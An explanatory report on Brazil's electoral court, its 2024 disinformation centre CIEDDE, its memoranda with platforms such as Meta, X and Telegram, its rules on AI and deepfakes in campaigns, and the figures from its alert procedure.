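# Brazil's electoral court, its 2024 agreements with platforms and its disinformation centre (CIEDDE)

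## Why the electoral court created a disinformation centre

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) organises the country's elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges electoral disputes. On 12 March 2024, almost seven months before nationwide municipal elections, the court's president created the Integrated Centre for Confronting Disinformation and Defending Democracy (CIEDDE, from its Portuguese initials). The centre was meant to coordinate electoral courts, prosecutors, police, government departments and social media companies against electoral disinformation, including deepfakes (synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice). In August 2024 the court also signed memoranda of understanding with seven platform companies.

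### A court that runs elections

*Election Integrity in the Digital Age* (Saab and Giannaccini, 2024), a risk assessment for the Berlin organisation Democracy Reporting International, notes that a court runs Brazil's elections. In many countries an independent commission or a ministry does this. The Brazilian court, known as the TSE, has seven judges. In June 2024, three came from the Supreme Federal Court, two from the Superior Court of Justice and two from the legal profession, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato.

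The TSE acted as administrator, rule-maker and judge in the 2022 general election, according to its *Relatório de Gestão 2022-2024* (2024), a report on its president's term. It deployed 577,125 voting machines in 5,570 municipalities and at 181 places abroad. It banned guns within 100 metres of polling stations from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also ruled on who could stand and punished parties that had cheated on the quota for women candidates.

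The court issues its general rules as resolutions, which bind candidates, parties and companies, and updates them for every election (Correio Braziliense, *TSE contra a desinformação*, 2026). The most important here is Resolution 23.610 of 2019 on electoral advertising (below, the propaganda resolution). Resolution 23.732 of 27 February 2024 amended it to add rules on artificial intelligence.

The electoral court can write a rule, apply it and settle the resulting dispute without waiting for another institution, which saves time in an official campaign that lasted about seven weeks in 2024. It also means that the court decides what people may post during a campaign and hears their objections to those decisions. Saab and Giannaccini report that some critics regard the court's oversight of social media, including its right to block accounts, as an illegitimate limit on free speech.

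The TSE sits above 27 regional electoral courts (Tribunais Regionais Eleitorais, TREs), one for each of the 26 states and one for the Federal District. Below the TREs, individual judges are in charge of electoral zones. Brazil had 2,637 of these zones in 2022. In a municipal election, the local judge registers the candidates and hears complaints about their advertising, so a mayoral candidate who objects to a fake video goes to that judge first. Appeals go to the TRE and may then reach the TSE.

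The 2024 elections put a heavy load on that structure. More than 153 million people were entitled to vote, and the TSE expected about 630,000 candidates for mayor, deputy mayor and councillor in 5,569 municipalities (many accounts give 5,570, the figure for the 2022 general election). The first round was on 6 October, with runoffs on 27 October in cities with more than 200,000 voters where no candidate for mayor had won over half the vote.

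### How the court came to act on disinformation

Brazil's main internet law is the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, which sets out rights and duties for internet use. As it stood in 2024, its Article 19 made a platform liable for users' posts only if the platform had ignored a court order to act, with exceptions for cases such as copyright infringement and the unauthorised sharing of private material. Judges therefore dealt with harmful posts case by case, and Congress had passed no general law on the duties of platforms. Saab and Giannaccini trace the TSE's role to that gap, arguing that the court took up the subject of online speech in elections because there was no effective law on it.

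Brazil's electoral court (TSE) created the centre in stages. *Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2024), the court's strategic plan for that year's elections, traces this work to December 2017, when the TSE set up an advisory council on the internet and elections. In 2018 the court signed agreements with political parties, media associations, Google and Facebook. Then, during that year's campaign, false stories began to target the electoral courts themselves, and the TSE had to improvise. It formed a crisis cabinet with prosecutors, the executive and the bar association, assembled a team to map rumours, and opened a web page of corrections.

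In August 2019 the court launched a programme for the 2020 municipal elections, which eventually involved more than 60 organisations. Most of its methods needed no judicial order. Nine fact-checking organisations published 274 articles. A WhatsApp chatbot exchanged almost 20 million messages with voters, and WhatsApp banned 1,042 accounts reported through a channel for bulk messaging complaints. These figures do not measure how much false content voters saw or believed.

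After the 2020 vote, the court decided that a programme tied to the electoral calendar was not enough, because stories about rigged elections kept circulating in years without elections. It made the programme permanent on 4 August 2021, through Ordinance 510. (Saab and Giannaccini date the permanent programme to August 2019, when the temporary one began.) For the 2022 elections, the court gave the programme a dedicated staff, the special advisory office on disinformation (AEED). Platforms, news organisations, fact-checkers, universities, parties and public bodies join as partners, and TSE's *Relatório de Ações e Resultados Eleições 2024* (2024) counts 165 of them.

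Under the TSE's plan, the programme defines disinformation very broadly, as content that is false, mistaken, imprecise, out of context or sensationalist, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. But it deals only with falsehoods about the electoral courts, the voting machines and the electoral process, and excludes attacks on candidates and parties unless they could damage the credibility of the election itself. The programme is administrative and carries no penalties. Police, prosecutors and judges are still responsible for investigation and punishment.

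The programme faced a much harder election in 2022. President Jair Bolsonaro, who was seeking a second term, had encouraged voters to distrust the voting machines. Members of the public sent 43,559 reports of suspected disinformation through the court's new online system, SIADE. On 20 October, ten days before the runoff, the court approved a further resolution against claims about the electoral process that were known to be untrue or seriously out of context. Bolsonaro lost, and on 8 January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress. Saab and Giannaccini observe that claims of election fraud continued to mobilise them after his defeat.

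The TSE entered 2024 with a programme, a reporting system and many partners already in place. Two circumstances help to explain why it also wanted a centre. It had just written its first rules on AI in campaigns, including a ban on deepfakes, and someone had to make sure that the 27 regional electoral courts (TREs) and many companies applied them. The elections were also local, which spread disputes across the whole country. The TSE makes this connection in its management report, which says the centre would have a real-time communication network with all 27 TREs to make action against false content and irregular uses of AI more effective.

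### Ordinance 180

The founding document, Ordinance 180 of 12 March 2024, fills less than two pages. Alexandre de Moraes, then the court's president, issued it under the president's administrative powers.

The president of the TSE chairs the centre. In the ordinance the TSE (2024) assigns seven other seats to people from inside the court:

- the secretary-general of the president's office
- the director-general of the court's administration
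- the director of its judicial training school
- two auxiliary judges from the president's office
- the secretary for communication
- the head of the AEED

Four outside bodies are invited to take part: the Prosecutor General's office, the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, the Federal Council of the Brazilian Bar Association, and Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. The court's president may also invite other public or private institutions, expressly including social networks and messaging services. Fact-checkers, academics and civil society groups have no seats of their own, although many are partners in the permanent programme. Three of the seven internal members come from the president's office, so the centre depends a good deal on who is president of the court.

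Its four tasks are as follows.

1. During the election period, promote cooperation between the electoral courts, public bodies and private entities, especially social networks and messaging services, to secure compliance with the propaganda resolution.
2. Coordinate courses, seminars and studies on citizenship, democracy, digital rights and electoral disinformation.
3. Organise advertising campaigns against disinformation, hate speech and anti-democratic speech, and in defence of democracy and the electoral courts.
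4. Suggest changes in the rules to the bodies that have the power to make them.

Under the first task, the centre is to help the TREs with "improving the regular use of artificial intelligence in the electoral sphere", "combating disinformation and deepfake", and protecting voters' freedom of choice. "Regular" here means within the rules. The clause is written on the assumption that campaigns will use AI, and the propaganda resolution defines which uses are permitted.

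None of the centre's four tasks includes the power to order the removal of a post, fine a company or open a case. Formally, the centre's role is to coordinate, while judges make those decisions. But the judge who chairs the centre also presides over the court that can issue such orders, so a platform would have reason to take the centre's requests seriously even without an order.

The centre's remit is wider than the permanent programme's in one respect. It covers hate speech and discriminatory and anti-democratic speech in the electoral sphere, and because the propaganda resolution governs all campaign advertising, the first task also covers material about individual candidates, which the programme mostly leaves aside. Organisationally, though, the two overlap. The TSE's strategic plan lists the creation of the centre as a project of the programme, and the AEED carries out the programme's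 work jointly with the centre. The ordinance provides no separate budget, and existing units of the court supply the technical and logistical support. This makes it hard for an outsider to distinguish the centre's achievements from the programme's.

### What the partners signed

A TSE ordinance cannot bind a ministry or a bar association, so the court signed a technical cooperation agreement with each partner, including four on the day it opened the centre. In their agreement, the court and the justice ministry made six commitments (TSE, 2024). They agreed to cooperate at the administrative level, to exchange information and speed up communication between public bodies and platforms within the limits of data protection law, and to defend the integrity of elections and the reliability of the voting machines, through public statements if necessary. They also agreed to promote compliance with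 the propaganda resolution, in a clause that repeats the ordinance's wording on AI and deepfakes, and to help with courses and with advertising campaigns.

The agreement involved no money, and each side's staff stayed with their own employer. It ran for two years and could be extended, and either party could leave at any time by written notice. Without an extension, it would have lapsed in March 2026, months before that year's general elections.

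The TSE's agreements with the federal prosecutors, the bar association and Anatel contain the same six commitments, in nearly the same words, and run for the same two-year term. The partners differ in the authority they already had. Prosecutors can bring cases, and Paulo Gonet Branco, who signed for them, was also the chief electoral prosecutor. Anatel, the regulator, helps block websites. Under a separate agreement, described in the TSE's management report, the court sends it blocking orders electronically instead of having court officers deliver them. The bar association has no comparable power over online content, and the commitments on education and public statements suit it best.

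The federal police and the attorney general's office, whose lawyers represent the federal government in court, also joined on 3 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AGU-Ciedde technical cooperation agreement to combat fake news and hate speech* (2024) records the same date. The TSE's agreement with the police is number 12, lower than three of those from March, which suggests that the court had prepared it with the first batch. The attorney general's office joined under the provision that lets the president invite further institutions. Its agreement with the TSE goes beyond the standard text by requiring the parties to keep sensitive information secret and to take effective measures to protect personal data.

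Every agreement preserves the independence of the officials who handle cases, so a prosecutor or police officer who receives material from the centre can choose not to act on it. The commitments are so general that they are hard to break and offer little to measure performance against. The attached timetables are more definite. The March partners were to meet on 4 and 18 April and approve a procedure for passing information between them by 30 April; the April partners' deadline for approval was 20 May. Meetings would then be monthly until August and fortnightly in September. Teams would work together continuously, on a rota, around each round of voting, from 30 September to 7 October and from 20 to 28 October. The timetables were drawn up in advance, so they do not show whether the meetings took place.

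At the signing ceremony, the justice minister, Ricardo Lewandowski, said that the state would not hesitate to use "police power" against fake news during the election. Rede Onda Digital's *Lewandowski fala em usar poder de polícia contra fake news* (2024) also reports him saying that Moraes wanted the centre to emphasise education. The ordinance covers both, since the first of its four tasks is about enforcing rules and two others are educational.

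### A new president before the platforms signed

Moraes left the court's presidency before the elections for which he had created the centre. According to the TSE's *Rol de Responsáveis do Exercício* (2024), an official list of office-holders, his presidency ran from 16 August 2022 to 2 June 2024, and Cármen Lúcia took over the next day. She had won the judges' vote on 7 May by six to one, but the vote was a formality because the presidency lasts at most two years and passes to the longest-serving Supreme Court judge on the TSE.

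Moraes had a reputation for open confrontation with Bolsonaro's movement. O Mundo Diplomático's *Cármen Lúcia é eleita presidente do TSE* (2024), which draws on reporting by the news site UOL, predicted that Cármen Lúcia would be as firm as Moraes on disinformation but would clash less in public. Before taking office, she held initial talks with Meta and Google about the elections and the centre. Two months after the centre opened, the companies' representatives were unsure how it would work in practice. Their doubts are understandable, since the public partners themselves had until 20 May to settle how they would pass information to one another.

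The platforms made their own commitments in August 2024, five months after Moraes founded the centre. The court had reached similar understandings with platforms for the 2022 election. This time Cármen Lúcia represented the court, according to the TSE's memorandum with Meta's Brazilian subsidiary (2024).

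## What the platforms agreed to do

In the seven memoranda, platform companies agreed to spread official information, train court staff and review alerts, which are individual reports entered in SIADE. No company agreed to remove a post simply because the TSE had reported it.

The companies signed their memoranda between 1 and 6 August 2024, and Cármen Lúcia added the court's last signature on 7 August, nine days before the official campaign began. The table compares the TSE's memorandum with Meta, which covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, to its 2024 memoranda with Google, the short-video apps TikTok and Kwai, the messaging service Telegram, LinkedIn and X.

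| Company | Main services promised | Standard for judging an alert | Penalty for non-performance | Exit and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Election messages on Facebook and Instagram; a WhatsApp channel for the TSE; training; pauses in campaign advertising | The law and its own policies | Expressly excluded | Either side may leave; end of 2024 |
| Google | A collection of civic apps; a page on search trends; training | Its own policies | No clause | Either side, by written notice; end of 2024 |
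| TikTok | An election information page; labels linking to the electoral courts' website; training | TSE sorts by law and past rulings, then TikTok applies its own policies | No clause | Either side, by written notice; end of 2024 |
| Kwai | Information pages; live broadcasts; training; its election policies in plain language | The propaganda resolution | No clause | Either side, by written notice; end of 2025 |
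| Telegram | A verified TSE channel; technical help with a chatbot; training | The propaganda resolution | Expressly excluded, including fines | Either side, by written notice; end of 2025 |
| LinkedIn | Edited election news; training; its transparency report in Portuguese | TSE sorts by past rulings, then LinkedIn applies its own policies | No clause | No exit clause; end of 2024 |
| X | Community Notes; training | Its own rules only | Expressly excluded | X alone, if official action substantially affects the cooperation; end of 2024 |

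### Whose rules apply

X accepted alerts about possible breaches of its own rules and agreed to act "exclusively" under those rules. It also stipulated that acting against a post did not automatically confirm that the user had broken electoral law. Meta agreed to consider both the law and its own policies, but an alert did not oblige it to do anything its policies did not support.

TSE staff would first compare alerts about content on TikTok and LinkedIn with the repository of decisions, the court's public collection of its rulings on disinformation, and the company would then apply its own policies. A post similar to one the court had already ruled unlawful could therefore stay online if the company's policies allowed it. Only Kwai and Telegram agreed to review alerts about breaches of the propaganda resolution without naming their own policies as the test. Neither agreement specifies what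 the company must do once it finds a breach.

Google's commitment to the centre is the weakest. Six companies agreed that they "will" cooperate with it, and Kwai also promised to appoint a representative to it. Google agreed only that it "may" (*poderá*) cooperate, through specific actions that the two sides might settle later, though it promised an email address for receiving alerts. The TSE's report on the 2024 elections omits Google from its list of platforms in the centre's real-time communication network. That could be an oversight, but it is consistent with the memorandum's wording.

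Meta, Telegram and X each included a clause exempting them from liability and sanctions if they failed to keep their promises. Telegram was especially careful, since it only "declares the intention" to carry out the listed actions. The other four memoranda contain no penalty clause, so the difference is probably small in practice. The exemptions cover only the promises in the memoranda. A company that ignored an alert would either not breach its memorandum or face no penalty for doing so, but it could still be liable under the propaganda resolution, and it still had to obey court orders.

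None of the seven memoranda mentions artificial intelligence or deepfakes, although the ordinance that created the centre and the court's agreements with its public partners mention both. The Kwai and Telegram memoranda cover AI content indirectly, through the propaganda resolution. Under the other five, a company's response to an alert about a deepfake would depend largely on its own policies.

The TSE had to publish the full text of every memorandum, so anyone can check what the companies promised. But under Kwai's agreement, neither side may disclose information from their joint activities, including information about performance, without the other's consent.

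Microsoft did not sign a memorandum, though it often appears in lists of the signatories. The TSE's report names LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and LinkedIn's Brazilian company signed only for itself. The confusion may come from a separate agreement against disinformation that the Supreme Federal Court made with several technology companies in June 2024. Press reports named Microsoft as a party to that agreement.

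### What changed from 2022, and what the companies did

*Integridade da informação nas eleições e plataformas digitais* (Mendes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brazilian research institute IDP, compares the 2024 memoranda with those of 2020 and 2022. The 2024 memoranda were the first to tie the companies to the centre and to make SIADE the main channel for alerts. Meta also agreed to block advertisements from candidates, parties and coalitions on 4–7 and 25–28 October, around the two rounds of voting.

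The 2024 agreements omit some earlier promises. Google's 2022 memorandum covered training for the TSE as a "trusted flagger", which came with advanced reporting tools and feedback on decisions. TikTok had agreed to give the court feedback on its alerts and statistics on how it enforced its policies. Twitter, now X, had promised a search prompt that directed users to the TSE's website. In the section of its 2024 memorandum on reliable information, X offered only Community Notes, an existing feature that lets users add context to posts through notes that X's staff cannot edit.

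The TSE's report shows that the companies carried out many of their information and training commitments. Meta displayed the court's messages on voting day and held eight meetings at the regional electoral courts. TikTok visited seven of these courts and launched its information page and election labels. Google set up its search trends page and trained parties and fact-checkers. Kwai created election pages, including one on what campaigns may and may not do.

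Telegram fulfilled its offer to train TSE members by sending a link to a folder of explanations and answers to common questions. LinkedIn also supplied written material, which its memorandum allowed if training sessions proved impossible. The report gives almost no figures on how many people saw or used any of this. According to the report, Telegram responded to alerts and X helped review them, but its account of Google's work does not mention alerts.

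X could do little because the Supreme Federal Court suspended it throughout Brazil from 30 August to 8 October. Moraes ordered the suspension as a Supreme Court judge, a little over three weeks into the memorandum, after X had disobeyed court orders and failed to name a legal representative in the country. X was offline for most of the campaign and for the first round on 6 October, but returned in time for the runoffs. Before and after the suspension, it supplied an email address for SIADE, took part in a round table with court staff and published a page summarising its election rules.

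The suspension did not arise from the memorandum, which had no penalties to enforce. But it showed that a voluntary agreement mattered little once a company was in open conflict with the courts. It also makes it harder to compare platforms in 2024, because the most combative signatory was absent when there was probably the most election content.

### The duties that bind the platforms

The memoranda were voluntary, but the companies also had binding legal duties. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024) added these duties to the propaganda resolution five months before the memoranda.

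Article 9-D applies to any platform that carries political or electoral content. The platform must adopt and publicise measures to prevent or reduce the circulation of claims that are "notoriously untrue" or seriously out of context and that could damage the integrity of the electoral process. The article lists what this includes:

- terms of use and content policies that serve this aim, and that the platform actually applies
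- effective channels for reporting content
- preventive and corrective action, including changes to recommendation systems
- openness about the results
- an assessment, in each election year, of the service's impact on the integrity of the election
- better technical and operational capacity

A platform may not sell promotion for such claims. If it detects them, or users report them, it must act immediately, without waiting for a judge, to stop their promotion and monetisation and to block access to them. The electoral courts can also order a platform to promote a correction, free of charge, to the same audience that saw the original paid post.

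Article 9-E deals with liability. During the election period, platforms are jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if they do not immediately take down content and accounts in five situations:

1. conduct that amounts to certain crimes against democracy
2. notoriously untrue or seriously decontextualised claims that affect the integrity of the electoral process, including voting and counting
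3. serious and immediate threats of violence against electoral judges, prosecutors or court staff, or against court buildings
4. hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi ideology
5. manipulated or AI-generated content without the required label

Article 9-E departed sharply from the court-order rule in Article 19 of the Marco Civil. It also differs from the memoranda. Under X's memorandum, the company would judge an alert by its own rules and face no sanction, whereas under Article 9-E it could be liable for the same post even if no one had sent it an alert.

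The resolution's rules on advertising had the clearest effect on a company's business. Article 27-A requires any platform that sells political advertising to keep a library where the public can follow the advertisements' content, cost, sponsors and audience in real time. The library must be searchable and allow outsiders to collect its data automatically. The rule covers advertising about elections, parties, candidates, serving politicians, bills or government proposals, however the platform classifies it. Companies that already sold such advertising had 60 days to comply.

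In April 2024 Google announced that it would stop accepting political advertisements in Brazil from May, including on its search engine and YouTube. It linked the decision to the court's new rules, which included a requirement intended to make political advertising more visible. TikTok and X did not allow political advertising in Brazil either. Meta continued to accept it and added details on targeting and reach to its advertisement library. Meta's memorandum is the only one that sets terms for campaign advertising. The pauses around voting days applied only to accounts that candidates and parties had declared to the electoral courts, so they would not have stopped an illegal advertisement from an undeclared account.

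### Too weak or too strong?

Given the terms in the table, one could object that voluntary memoranda achieve very little. The companies mostly applied their own rules, chose what to report and risked nothing if they did not keep their commitments. Mendes and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022, when no platform promised to remove content the court reported.

The results from 2022 were better than those terms suggest. According to TSE figures cited by Mendes and colleagues, Meta received 530 alerts through its channel and acted on 85% of the content. TikTok received 128 links and removed 106. Meta also rejected 135,000 political advertisements. Google and Twitter supplied no figures on alerts, so the average across all platforms could have been much lower.

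These numbers show that two companies usually acted when the court flagged something, even though they had no obligation to. It is unclear from them how much false material nobody reported, or how much the companies would have removed anyway. The figure for advertisements is particularly hard to interpret, because it counts only those Meta rejected, not the misleading ones it accepted. There is even less evidence for 2024. Mendes and colleagues note that the court published no response rates or moderation results for each platform, and they call the memoranda still "incipient" as a form of co-regulation, in which a public body sets the aims and companies carry them out under supervision. They do value the regular contact, through which the court learned how the platforms work.

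*Current Challenges in Digital Elections* (Kira, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) argues that the binding duties in Article 9-D influenced what the companies did in 2024, citing Meta's election messages, reporting channels and training. This is plausible but hard to establish, because the 2022 memoranda already provided for training and for a channel between Meta and the court, two years before Article 9-D existed.

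The opposite objection is that the resolution is too strong. Article 9-E makes it risky for platforms to leave an unlawful post online but does not penalise them for deleting a lawful one. Platforms must also decide "immediately" whether a claim is seriously out of context, which is often a matter of judgement. Kira and colleagues report that civil society groups and legal experts feared companies would take down borderline posts to protect themselves. *Protegendo o oásis enquanto aprendemos a usá-lo*, a study written before the 2024 vote, recommended legal action to have the provisions declared unconstitutional, or pressure to repeal the resolution after the elections. It also called for legal support for local journalists convicted under the provisions.

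Other critics argue that the TSE exceeded its authority, which they say is limited to filling in the details of electoral law and doesn't extend to contradicting a federal statute. Congress had decided in the Marco Civil that platforms should normally be liable only after a court order. Defenders of the TSE can point to two Supreme Federal Court rulings. The first, in December 2023, upheld an earlier TSE resolution against disinformation and recognised the TSE's power to regulate conduct on platforms during elections. The second, in June 2025, widened platforms' liability under the Marco Civil itself while preserving the TSE's authority over electoral matters. Neither ruling settles whether Article 9-E was lawful in 2024, but the second brought general law considerably closer to the article.

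There is little sign that courts used the new liability rules. In May 2025 the TSE told Kira and colleagues that it had found no precedents applying Article 9-D or Article 9-E. This weakens the claim that the rules led to widespread punishment. Platforms may still have removed too much, since deleting lawful posts to avoid liability would not lead to a court case. Only data on what platforms removed and why could show whether this happened, and the companies have not published enough of it.

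Kira and colleagues are broadly sympathetic to the resolution, but they wanted the 2024 rules to remain in force for the 2026 general elections "with the notable exception of the controversial Article 9-E". Several of them sat on the committee that advised the TSE on digital integrity, and two also coordinated the IDP study. The free-expression organisation Artigo 19 (2026) also listed platform liability among its reservations about the rules for 2026, questioning whether the resolution was internally consistent and how it fitted with the Supreme Federal Court's ruling.

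### New agreements and compulsory plans in 2026

For the 2026 general elections, the TSE kept the memoranda and added a stronger instrument. On 16 July 2026, its new president, Kassio Nunes Marques, met representatives of the same seven companies, which signed new memoranda and formally joined the permanent programme. According to Correio Braziliense, the agreements set out actions for each company, such as spreading official information and making users aware of disinformation. Luís Antônio da Silva Filho, an electoral lawyer, told the newspaper that such partnerships help get unlawful content removed, but are limited by the platforms' own criteria and slow compliance with court decisions.

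The compliance plan is the stronger instrument. The TSE added this requirement to its rules in March 2026 and set out the details in late July (Martins, 2026, *Brazil's Electoral Court Wants Platform Compliance Plans. Can It Enforce Them?*). It applies to platforms with more than five million users in Brazil, either alone or combined with others in the same corporate group, but not to email or online meeting services. Each platform had to explain by 16 August how it receives and carries out court orders, what criteria it uses to identify risks and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and, if it offers generative AI, what safeguards it has adopted. Each plan has a public part and a more detailed part for the TSE and its collaborators.

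Unlike the memoranda, the plans come with consequences. A company that misses the deadline can fall under "direct regulatory supervision", in which the TSE orders it to hand over information, indicators and data. It can also lose the right to run political advertisements, though this would have little effect on companies that do not sell them. Google, TikTok and X did not sell them in 2024.

Tatiana Dourado, a communication scholar who spoke to Martins, sees the plans as a move from reacting to false content towards preventing harm, but doubts that the TSE has the capacity to follow up every plan. Andressa Michelotti, a political scientist, says that platforms now have smaller moderation teams and may find it easier to remove content than to judge it carefully by the deadline.

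If the plans contain the qualitative and quantitative indicators that Dourado describes, they could provide some of the evidence missing for 2024. Martins's article appeared ten days before the deadline, so it does not show whether the companies filed their plans or how much of them the public can read.

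## How a complaint was handled, and what the figures show

The court's procedure for alerts dates from 27 May 2024, ten weeks before the memoranda. The TSE's *Manual de Procedimentos* (2024) sets it out in nine pages. The manual gave platforms two hours to review an alert, but Meta, TikTok and X later agreed to 24 hours.

### The path of an alert

Suppose that in September 2024 a voter in Curitiba, Paraná, saw an Instagram post claiming that the city's voting machines were rigged. The voter could report it through SIADE, the online system that political parties, public bodies and the permanent programme's partners also used.

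The voter first chose a category of disinformation. There were eight, according to the TSE's *Elections 2024*, an English-language page about the centre. All came from the propaganda resolution, and each had an explanation and a link to past rulings. (The older version of SIADE had four, including one for unsolicited election messages on WhatsApp.) The voter then gave the post's web address and could attach files.

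SIADE gave the alert a number, and software that included AI tools checked whether anyone had already reported the same link. If so, it attached the new alert to the earlier one. This saved staff from repeating work, but it only caught identical links, so the same video at a different link went to staff as a new alert.

Staff closed any alert outside the scope of Article 9-E, the list of content for which platforms are liable. For the rest, they searched the repository of decisions for a ruling on identical content or on content with "substantial similarity", such as a re-edited video. The repository is on the SIADE page and groups the TSE's rulings by subject, including falsehoods about the electoral courts, attacks on their staff, hate speech, and AI content that lacks a label or spreads disinformation.

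The staff then sent the alert to several places at once:

- the TSE's communication department, which looked for an existing fact-check or started one
- the platform, which had two hours to decide whether the post broke electoral law, using the repository as a guide
- the TRE, if the matter was confined to one municipality, as in the Curitiba example

Platforms that had not joined the centre received the alert by email, with the same deadline. If staff saw signs of a crime while sorting complaints, they told federal prosecutors and the federal police immediately, without waiting for the platform.

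After two hours the alert came back to the centre. Staff closed it if the platform had acted, for instance by removing the post, or if they found nothing relevant to electoral law. Otherwise they sent a report to the office of the TSE's president. If the TSE had already ruled on the same facts, the president could order the platform to remove the post or block the account at once. The centre passed the order to the platform and to Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, and the alert kept a red flag until they had complied. The president could also refer the matter to prosecutors, the police, the bar association or the attorney general's office, which could file a civil suit.

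The requirement for an earlier ruling considerably limits the president's power, because the president can extend a decision that judges have already made to copies of the same post but cannot decide alone to remove a new kind of post. It also makes the quick route useless against a new falsehood. The TSE had ruled on claims about rigged machines many times, so staff would probably have found a match for the Curitiba post. They would have been less likely to find one for the forged medical report that Pablo Marçal, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, published to link his rival Guilherme Boulos to drug use. *Integridade do sufrágio em ecossistemas digitais*, by Damasceno, Barel and Costa, records that the Instagram post had 299,289 likes and 40,694 comments before an electoral court ordered its removal.

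### Where practice differed from the manual

The manual set a two-hour deadline, but it was the court's own document and could not bind companies. In their memoranda, Meta, TikTok and X had accepted a deadline of 24 hours. If Meta had used all 24 hours on the Curitiba post, the alert would have returned to the centre after two hours with no action recorded, and the manual would then have required a report to the president. The published figures do not show whether staff in such cases waited longer than the manual allowed or reported companies that were still within their agreed time.

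The manual and the TSE's report on the 2024 elections also differ on the standard for judging a post. Under the manual, platforms were to assess alerts against electoral law. In the report, the TSE says they checked for violations of their own terms of use, which is closer to what most of the memoranda provided for. A platform could therefore keep a post that broke electoral law but not its own rules. The court's president could still order its removal, but only on the basis of an earlier ruling.

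A third difference may have been in which alerts staff closed at the start. The manual defines the scope using Article 9-E, which would cover an unlabelled AI video of a candidate. According to the TSE's report, the test was the scope of the permanent programme, which would mostly not cover such a video. If staff applied the programme's definition strictly, they would have closed some alerts that they should have pursued under the manual. But the manual also calls its own test "the scope of the programme", so the two documents may be loosely describing the same practice.

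In some respects, staff did more than the manual required. They added fact-checks or official statements to alerts before forwarding them to platforms, so that reviewers could see why a claim was false. They also ran a WhatsApp group to share instructions and corrections with contacts at the regional electoral courts (TREs).

### What happened to 5,250 alerts

SIADE received 5,250 alerts between 4 June and 27 October 2024, the day of the runoffs. That is an average of 36 a day, or slightly less than one per municipality over the whole period. The daily average rose from about three in June to 67 in September and 72 in October.

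These numbers are small for a nationwide election, and only 12% of what the system received in 2022. Local campaigns may have produced fewer falsehoods about the voting system than that year's presidential race. People may also not have known about SIADE, or may have preferred to report posts elsewhere. A candidate who wanted a post removed had good reason to go straight to the local electoral judge, who could order its removal.

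The TSE reports four results of the AEED's sorting:

- The AEED closed 1,972 alerts (38%) because they lacked basic information or were out of scope.
- It sent 1,287 (25%) to the TREs because they concerned local matters.
- It sent 2,127 (41%) to platforms.
- It analysed 255 (5%) that concerned national matters, including attacks on the electoral system.

These add up to 5,641, which is 391 more than the total, because an alert could go to both a TRE and a platform. CIEDDE's own tally, *Dados consolidados*, helps explain the overlap by giving the number of alerts for each service.

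| Service | Alerts received | Sent to the platform | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 1,737 | 1,737 | 100% |
| Instagram | 1,426 | 93 | 7% |
| Unlisted or independent sites | 948 | none listed | – |
| Facebook | 771 | 81 | 11% |
| X | 182 | 152 | 84% |
| YouTube | 85 | 23 | 27% |
| TikTok | 57 | 21 | 37% |
| Telegram | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Kwai, LinkedIn and Threads | 19 | 5 | 26% |
| Total | 5,250 | 2,127 | 41% |

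The centre forwarded all 1,737 reports from the public about WhatsApp. It seems unlikely that every one was complete and within scope, so staff probably passed them on without sorting them. According to the TSE's report, the alerts went to platforms for analysis of their content and of possible bulk messaging. The second purpose suits WhatsApp better, because the company cannot read encrypted private messages but can detect and ban accounts that send messages in bulk.

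The WhatsApp, closed, local and national alerts add up to 5,251, one more than the total. The TSE therefore probably counted the 390 alerts sent to other platforms twice, once on their own and once in the local and national groups.

Outside WhatsApp, staff seem to have closed 56% of alerts and sent only 11% to a platform, which is fewer than three a day. The headline figure of 2,127 may therefore give the wrong impression that the court asked platforms to review a large share of what people reported. The share sent to a platform ranged from 7% for Instagram to 84% for X. Perhaps the reported posts on X more often concerned the voting system, but the TSE has published no breakdown by subject to test this.

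Among the TREs, São Paulo's received 432 alerts, a third of the total, followed by Minas Gerais with 156 and Paraná with 139. Tocantins received none. CIEDDE lists these as alerts the TREs "handled", while the TSE's report counts them as alerts sent to them. Neither document shows how often a regional court ordered a removal, opened a case or decided to do nothing.

Public bodies took 147 actions on at least 70 alerts, or 1.3% of all those received. The Prosecutor General's office took 70, Anatel 44 and the federal police 33. The justice ministry, the attorney general's office and the bar association took none, although all three had signed agreements with the court. According to the TSE, most of the 147 were internal steps, such as opening a police inquiry or entering a case in a system. The figures do not include charges or convictions.

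The court published no count of the posts that platforms removed, no response times and no number of alerts about AI. It should hold much of this information. The new version of SIADE had fields where each platform recorded what it did with a post and why, and the AEED checked whether the platform had done what it recorded. From July to October the AEED also wrote 110 daily monitoring reports, which drew the president's attention to difficult cases. The manual required the court's technology department to build automatic reports on alerts by category and on the measures taken. Damasceno and colleagues, who think well of the programme, recommend that the court adopt public metrics and keep records that others can audit.

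The published results include 2,127 referrals but no count of removals, so they show how active the court was but not how often platforms removed content in response to its alerts.

### Should a court ask for removals?

A court normally waits for a dispute and hears both sides. In this procedure, the TSE's staff asked a company to review a user's post, reported the company to the court's president if it did not act, and passed signs of a crime to prosecutors and police. The president could then order the removal. A user who challenged the order could end up before the TSE, where the same president would be one of the judges. The electoral courts would also try the case if the police pursued it as an electoral crime. Critics can fairly object, on separation-of-powers grounds, that one institution should not do all of this.

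The free speech objection is most serious where the court gave no order. When a platform removed a post under its own terms after an alert, there was no ruling to appeal. The manual has no step for telling users that someone has reported their post or for hearing their side. Users might have known that Instagram had deleted their post without knowing that the electoral court had asked Instagram to review it.

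Ricardo Lewandowski, then justice minister, anticipated some of this criticism when the centre opened. According to Rede Onda Digital, he said that the centre would not be a censorship body and that the ministry's participation fulfilled the constitutional principle that the branches of government are independent but work in harmony. This reasonably answers the complaint that ministries and courts were working together, but it does not address a judge's role in a complaint that the same judge may later have to decide.

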